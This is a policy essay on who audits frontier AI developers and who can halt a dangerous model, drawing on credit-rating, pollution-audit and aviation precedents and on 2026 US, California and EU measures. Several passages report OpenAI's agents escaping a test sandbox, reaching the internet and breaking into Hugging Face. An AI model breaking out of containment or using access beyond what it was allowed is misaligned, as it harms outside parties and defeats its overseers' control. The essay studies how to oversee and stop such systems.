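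OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. Some secrecy was sensible, since full details could help somebody evade the monitoring. But OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. They had more freedom in August with METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an account of the Hugging Face break-in based on six days on OpenAI's premises. In that report, they could tell readers that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had deeper access in the later review but could say less about what readers were missing. They expect future reviews to be more transparent.

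Auditors' need for companies' permission is probably a bigger obstacle to their independence than money. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models, but it still needs their permission to work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR has published unflattering findings about OpenAI, and OpenAI has still invited it back. But if a company stopped inviting an evaluator that was too critical, the public might never find out.

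In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, partly to meet its promises in the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will get some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which sounds more like consulting than auditing.

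Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who has worked inside one developer might carry its secrets to another. A developer that can choose its evaluators can pick people it trusts to keep its secrets, but it can also pick people it trusts not to be too critical.

### When the seller pays for the rating

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but since the 1970s the seller of the bond has usually paid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and could ask several agencies what grade they would give before hiring one. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares AI audits to this system because a developer could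 also shop around for a lenient auditor.

The agencies also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country, so the downgrades do not prove that the fees were to blame. Better evidence comes from a 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, which compared the grades that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave to the same corporate bonds in an earlier period. Moody's began charging sellers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In between, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades than Moody's. After it switched, its grades rose to match. The rise came in bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality, where the temptation to give high grades was greatest.

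Competition among credit rating agencies did not obviously make their ratings more reliable. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher grades, and those grades became worse at predicting default. Companies usually compete on quality because their customers want it, but the agencies' customers were the bond sellers, who wanted high grades. AI developers may want a careful audit for their own use, since it could catch a flaw before it causes a disaster, but they have less reason to want an unflattering audit made public.

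### Changing who the auditors worked for

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor and sent the report to the state regulator, which could order a badly polluting plant to close. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

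The economists worked with the regulator to put about half the factories, chosen at random, under new rules. The economists assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so the auditors no longer worked for the factories they checked. Engineers also revisited a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors.

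Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' engineers measured the same chimneys and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. Some auditors worked for both groups of factories in the same year, and they became more honest only where the new rules applied. So most of the false reports were due to the old system, rather than to a few dishonest audit firms that the state could have struck off.

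The factories under the new rules cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much emissions vary between plants) on average. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator knew their true emissions. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, the same economists found that roughly doubling government inspections barely reduced pollution, so more visits alone would probably not have had this effect. The state adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

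The experiment tested all the new rules together, so it cannot show which mattered most. If a central fund alone would have been enough, reforming AI audits might be fairly cheap. If the honest reports depended on the repeat measurements, AI audits would be harder to reform. An engineer can measure a chimney again a week later, but an AI developer may have changed its model and monitoring by then. Keeping a copy of the tested model and automating the tests could help a second team repeat them, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

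The AI industry also has far fewer companies and auditors than Gujarat's audit market had. An auditor in Gujarat who offended one factory could find work at hundreds of others, but an AI auditor has only a handful of frontier developers to work for. Gujarat's regulator had a legal limit on particulates to enforce, and there is no equivalent number for the safety of an AI model.

### California's two auditing laws

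On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Starting in January 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bans anyone from selling or conducting an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws unless they have registered with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors must publish their procedures, and the agency can remove those that break the rules.

The law deals with some conflicts of interest. An auditor cannot check its own work, so Goodfire probably could not help build a safeguard at OpenAI and then audit it for compliance. An auditor also cannot assign anyone who was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. Members of the audit team cannot look for a job with the company during the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait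 a year. American law on financial audits is stricter on this point, because an accounting firm normally cannot audit a company whose finance chief worked on that audit within the past year.

Under the law, "reasonable compensation" is not by itself a conflict of interest, so the company can still choose and pay its auditor. The law also requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. In Gujarat, the regulator received the reports and could punish polluters, which may be why more honest reporting led to cleaner factories.

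The second law, SB 813, creates a more select group of auditors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency can designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. They may charge reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A company therefore cannot pay more for a good report, but it can still hire a different verifier the next year if the report is bad. The agency can suspend a verifier for conflicts of interest, misleading statements or poor security, and each verifier must report yearly on its methods and funding.

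Neither law requires companies to be audited. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813, calls its framework voluntary. Illinois requires yearly audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), but has no comparable system for approving auditors. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, but they choose the evaluators and can go without if they cannot find qualified ones.

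On September 18, Newsom moved the deadline for the rules on verifiers from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the register from January 2029 to December 2027 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). He also told officials to study whether large developers should have verifiers based permanently in their laboratories. Even on this timetable, the state would not approve its first verifier until nearly a year after OpenAI's July break-in.

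Another California law, SB 1119, does require independent child-safety audits, but only for operators of companion chatbots that children use. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary on Mondaq, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. None of the other AI and privacy bills in the summary gives victims that right. The combination should help, because an operator that hired a lenient auditor might still have to pay for the harm the auditor overlooked.

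### What an audit is worth in court

A company sued over harm from an AI system will want to show the jury a clean audit. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but an audit could count in the company's favour.

The clause may not change much, because American courts already treat following an industry standard as evidence of care but not as conclusive proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not equipping them with working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tugs had none. He reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. Under SB 813, a jury could similarly decide that an audit was too shallow.

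According to Weil, earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given companies a shield from tort liability if they met a private organization's standards. A shielded company would have had less reason to spend money on dangers the standards left out. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but a version without the shield passed at the end of August.

An audit can also help a victim. AB 1405 requires the report to describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, how to fix it, and requires the auditor to keep its records for ten years. If a developer ignored a warning and the flaw then hurt somebody, the victim's lawyers could ask for the report. This gives a developer a reason to fix what its auditor finds, but also a reason to limit what the auditor examines, or to have lawyers commission a confidential review instead, as companies do after data breaches. The report must list what the auditor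 did not examine, so anyone who read it could at least see those limits.

### Should auditors be insurers?

Supporters of private verifiers argue that officials know less about AI than the companies do and cannot rewrite rules fast enough. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the results it wants and license private regulators to compete to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a voluntary version that would protect certified developers from some lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813, has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

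Weil thinks competition between verifiers will make them lenient, as it seems to have done with credit rating agencies. Supporters answer that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that this requires officials who can second-guess technical judgements and resist powerful companies, and that a government with such officials would need private verifiers much less.

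The regulator in Gujarat only needed someone to repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements, rather than audit every factory itself. Checking some of the auditors' work takes fewer experts than running the whole system, though still more than most states have.

Weil's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do so, and would pay the claims if its assessment proved too generous. Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods and charges their manufacturers. Weil points out that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned down. The fees do little harm now, in Weil's view, because the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it might hurt, and they want a strict test. AI companies face less pressure from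 customers to test strictly, because their models can harm bystanders.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million from a developer over several years and finds a serious flaw. If it reports the flaw plainly, the developer has a 50% chance of hiring someone else. If it plays the flaw down, a disaster has a 1% chance of exposing the auditor and destroying its $100 million business. The table compares this with other arrangements, including an insurer that has sold the developer a $2 billion policy and would lose the same amount of business by being strict.

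| Arrangement | Expected cost of a plain report | Expected cost of playing the flaw down | Which is cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the auditor | $5 million | $1 million | Playing it down |
| The state assigns the auditor | $0 | $1 million | A plain report |
| The developer chooses, but a second team repeats one audit in five | $5 million | About $21 million | A plain report |
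| An insurer does the checking | $5 million | $20 million | A plain report |

The third row covers the case where the second team always finds the flaw and the auditor then loses its licence. On these figures, Weil is right that an insurer would be much stricter than an auditor chosen by the developer. But the state could get the same result by assigning auditors or repeating some of their work.

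The insurer's advantage also shrinks when a disaster is rare or hard to trace. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the insurer would expect to pay $2 million in claims, less than it might lose by being strict. Expected claims would also be less than that loss if the chance were 1% but only one disaster in five led to a successful claim. Repeat audits avoid this weakness because the second team can catch a lenient report before anything goes wrong.

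Weil accepts the point about rare catastrophes, since they would cost more than any insurer could pay. The proposal would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the largest risks. Weil also argues that the same precautions, such as secure test environments and close monitoring of agents, prevent both insurable losses and catastrophes. July's break-in partly supports this, because it did modest damage through a kind of failure that could have done far more.

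### How verifiers' supporters answer

Hadfield's proposal partly addresses the objection, because governments would hold private regulators responsible for results. If one regulator's clients had twice as many accidents as another's, officials could see that without understanding the models. This could work well for frequent harms such as bad medical advice, but it would work badly for catastrophes, because a lax regulator might have a perfect record until the first one.

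Under Ball's version, if a verifier lost its licence, its clients would presumably lose their protection from lawsuits, at least until they found another verifier. That should make developers less keen to choose the most lenient one. But this would work only if the state was willing to revoke a licence, which would expose several of the country's most valuable companies to lawsuits at once.

How the government pays verifiers also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a market of private regulators for AI. Paying the regulators only when they caught a dangerous company worked poorly, because companies learned to behave just well enough and the regulators then had little reason to invest in better tests. It worked better for the government to pay regulators unless it found that they had missed something they should have caught. This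 scheme is close to the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, and it also depends on someone checking the regulators' work.

Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to do that. Their example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux found that among auditors of foreign companies listed in America, those the board could inspect reported more problems than those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The countries that refused may differ in other ways, but his finding fits the evidence from Gujarat. Weil, Ball and one of Fathom's staff all co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the three sides may be closer than their proposals suggest, although the paper notes that its co-authors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

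### Taking the choice away from the company

On November 18 Newsom published recommendations that go well beyond the September laws. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would require independent testing against state minimum standards throughout training, development and release. Verifiers would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they were not independent or expert enough. They would also need enough access to the models to do the work, and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

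CalMatters adds that the panel asked the state to consider having officials assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. This is the American proposal closest to what Gujarat did, and it answers Weil's main objection. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a national body to accredit evaluators and handle their funding, because claims about AI safety rest on tests by the companies or by outsiders they select.

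None of the recommendations is law. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on December 7 and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new mortgage-backed security or similar product. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it.

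Having officials assign auditors would also require enough auditors to choose from. Few people outside the frontier developers know how to test their models, and the 12-month rule in AB 1405 excludes some of those who have recently left. If officials chose at random from the four groups that OpenAI signed up in November, they would still be choosing only among auditors OpenAI had approved.

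## Who can stop a dangerous release before anyone is hurt?

An auditor can warn a developer that a model is dangerous, but the developer usually decides how to respond. Its directors can overrule its managers, at least in theory. American officials have mostly relied on developers' promises, although in June 2026 they forced one company to suspend two models. Congress is considering laws that would give officials a proper power to order suspensions, which the European Commission already has.

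### What directors can do on paper

OpenAI began as a non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model has passed the company's own tests. OpenAI also promised Delaware's attorney general that directors would ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security.

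The committee can act only on what it knows. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when there was no release for the committee to refuse. The committee could have demanded a more secure sandbox if someone had told it about the sightings in May. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in and that executives had called for faster testing.

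Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, but it cannot itself stop a release. If the directors allowed a release that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees would have to replace the directors and hope the new ones acted in time. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

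Companies can also rewrite their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. At Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders hold most of the shareholder votes, so directors who blocked a release could lose their seats.

### Five days in November 2023

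On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the board's strongest power and removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No shareholder had the right to overrule them. But Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Five days later Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

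The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman is imperfect evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

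The board also gave employees almost no explanation. Directors might get more support if they published a specific finding, for example that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Delaying one release is also a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive. Still, employees who own shares lose money from a long delay too. A board that can legally stop a release may not be able to keep it stopped if most of the staff and the main investor disagree.

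### Promises to the White House

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to a report relayed by the Indian news agency IANS, the one-page document asks each company to have its own controls, a safety team, checks by independent auditors or evaluators, and a committee of directors that follows up on whether problems get fixed. None of these lets an outsider stop a release. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no duty that the federal government can enforce.

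The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan for technical safety controls |
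| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which is almost exactly the July problem. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November, so it had arguably met the deadline before accepting it.

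Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord as "a start". Trump defended self-policing, saying it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. METR and Redwood had recently written 91 pages about OpenAI's agents after a short visit, so part of the difficulty seems to be getting permission. The accord may have some indirect legal effect, because a company that publicly promises controls and doesn't introduce them could face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

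### A testing centre with $10 million

The government's own testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One bill in Congress defines a very large developer as one that has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. That is an average of at least $3.3 billion a year, more than 300 times CAISSI's budget.

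The centre has also lost two directors: one started in April and lasted only days, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now runs the centre as well. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

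Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders could judge the effects more easily if the centre still published its work.

In May several developers agreed to give the government's centre access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. An executive order of June 2 set up a wider voluntary scheme. It asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The tests are partly classified, according to AGORA's summary of the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, in ARI's *Coalition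 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It makes sense to classify tests of whether a model can break into computers, because developers and attackers could both learn from the questions. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing what happens when a model fails a test.

### When Washington did stop a model

Ten days after that order, the government showed that it could stop a model without a new law. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that, according to Anthropic, export controls halted access to what were then its two most advanced models on June 12, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

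Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries. They let officials act quickly, and American law exempts most export decisions from ordinary court review. This helps in an emergency but leaves a company with little protection if officials are wrong or have other motives. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, so any company that quarrels with the government has reason to worry about this power. Proposals in Congress try to keep the speed while adding a standard of evidence and a right to object.

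### Who would decide, and how fast

The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's bill from July, is the most detailed proposal. Anthropic circulated a rival draft, the AEGIS Act, which leaked in October. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third, which is known only from press reports.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
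|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | The government, in a way still under negotiation |
| On what evidence | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", or a preliminary one for the first 45 days | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Undecided, but developers would have a duty of care |
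| How fast | As soon as the company receives the order | Once the judge rules | Undecided |
| How a company can object | A hearing within the department, then a court | In court, before the model stops | In federal court |
| State laws it overrides | Disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | Some of the same laws | Some laws on catastrophic risk |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a threshold for catastrophe similar to Anthropic's but counts more kinds of danger, including help with chemical and nuclear weapons, and acts such as theft or murder by a model that no human is properly supervising. The Secretary could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output.

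Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier with continuous access. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within three days. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order without waiting for a technical assessment and, if the danger were urgent enough, without warning the company. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have thirty days to reach a decision and would have to show adequate evidence for the order.

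If both take the full time, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires on day 45. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Until there is a final order, a company can go to court only to argue that the law is unconstitutional. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are far more severe than any in the state laws.

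The sponsors argue for a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Rep. Obernolte's office (2026). Two less obvious weaknesses of the bill are that it uses the same computing threshold as California's law and that officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

The second weakness is the standard verifiers would use. They would check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A risk-neutral judge reasons in much the same way, and may approve a release that a cautious judge with the same information would refuse. By adopting this standard, the bill would favour release when people disagree about how much risk to accept.

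### Why Anthropic's draft caused a row

Anthropic's draft would apply only to the largest developers. The framework behind it covers companies with very large models and either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and hire evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report an imminent risk.

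Commerce would then have to persuade a judge. This need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and a judge is harder for the White House to influence than a Cabinet secretary. House Democrats have been investigating whether Nvidia shares linked to the family of Howard Lutnick, the current Commerce Secretary, affected decisions on chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues. The department says it followed proper procedure in the smuggling case that drew the most attention. The inquiry is a reason to want a check on the Secretary, whatever it finds.

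But the judge must first be convinced that the danger is imminent. Suppose experts think a model has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a judge might not consider a one-in-ten danger imminent, in which case the release would go ahead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would be off while the company argued its case, and a court could later overturn a final order only if it was unreasonable or unlawful. So the main difference between the two bills is whether the public or the company bears the risk while officials are unsure.

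Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Hashim (2026) was harsher, arguing in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. This criticism has some merit, because the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would presumably rule out another stop like the one in June. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause that binds even the president, but it covers only actions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials might still be able to use export controls for other reasons.

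Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised clearer language to let states set standards for evaluators and rules on a developer's ability to shut down a model, and said the draft already preserved ordinary liability claims under state law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this missed the point, because a company that opens negotiations with a weak bill will probably end up with a weaker one. By October 20 Anthropic had said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft was odd coming from a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just warned that agents could take over the internet within a year. Cimino said the ideas in Amodei's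 essay were too new to put into legal language.

### The senators' version

The Senate draft would intervene earlier, by requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. An official could then act on poor precautions without having to predict a disaster. But nobody had said publicly what "reasonable" would mean, and CAISI could not send auditors to every developer on its present budget.

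How the government would block a model was still under discussion, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting America's position in the AI race. Trump answered that existing law was enough.

### Would anyone have used the power in July?

The FRONTIER Act would have helped most in late May 2026, when one of OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. Unlike the definitions in California and New York, the act's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control over a model, even if nobody gets hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, this covers any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department.

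The same post complains that officials could see a lot but act only on large events. An agent that had reached the internet and done nothing there would hardly have justified an emergency order. Officials could have asked questions, which might have been enough to make OpenAI repair the sandbox before restarting its tests. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to go further and add rules on containing models to the bill. Such rules would probably have been more useful in the July incident than an emergency power, because the tests were risky whatever the model was about to do.

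Regulators also hesitate to use the powers they have. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft immediately. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the agency estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The agency grounded the model three days later, after China and the European Union had done so.

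The aviation regulator had a crash to study, decades of experience and an estimate of the danger, whereas a Commerce Secretary deciding on an AI model would probably have only a verifier's opinion, the company's denial and a small testing centre. The Secretary would also know that a mistaken order could cost an American company billions of dollars and help its foreign rivals. Having a verifier inside the company improves the evidence, but a federal official must still be willing to act on it.

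### After the November elections

None of the three drafts is close to becoming law. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026), and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the elections. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, is likely to replace him as chair. In October she published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

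The FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties, but its sponsors may be splitting. Trahan's revised version would leave stricter state laws in place and add disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without him. Other Democrats have proposed different measures. Crowell & Moring list a bill by Ted Lieu that would let the Homeland Security Secretary shut down AI systems after they cause certain catastrophes, too late for the first victims. Another, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

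On December 4, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should include or whether it should override state rules. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress because the public is paying more attention and states are passing laws. The main obstacle is still Trump, who would have to sign a bill that limits an industry he wants to speed up. He might find the FRONTIER Act easier to accept than a licensing law, since his Commerce Secretary would decide when to use it.

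### What the European Commission can already do

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. It can demand documents from the developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

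The Commission needs much less proof than American officials would under either the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk without showing that a catastrophe is imminent. But the AI Act sets no deadline for these steps, and the Commission can first hold talks with the developer and accept binding promises instead.

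A large developer that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, hundreds of times the largest fine in California or New York. A model withdrawn from Europe would still be available everywhere else, and the Commission may have no authority over a prototype that a company uses only internally.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or forced a model off the market in its first four months with these powers. Its record with the Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms, suggests enforcement may take years. It opened a formal case against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, its first fine under that law. Within weeks of the fine, the US State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner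 who had championed the law. An order to withdraw an American company's best model would probably provoke a stronger reaction.
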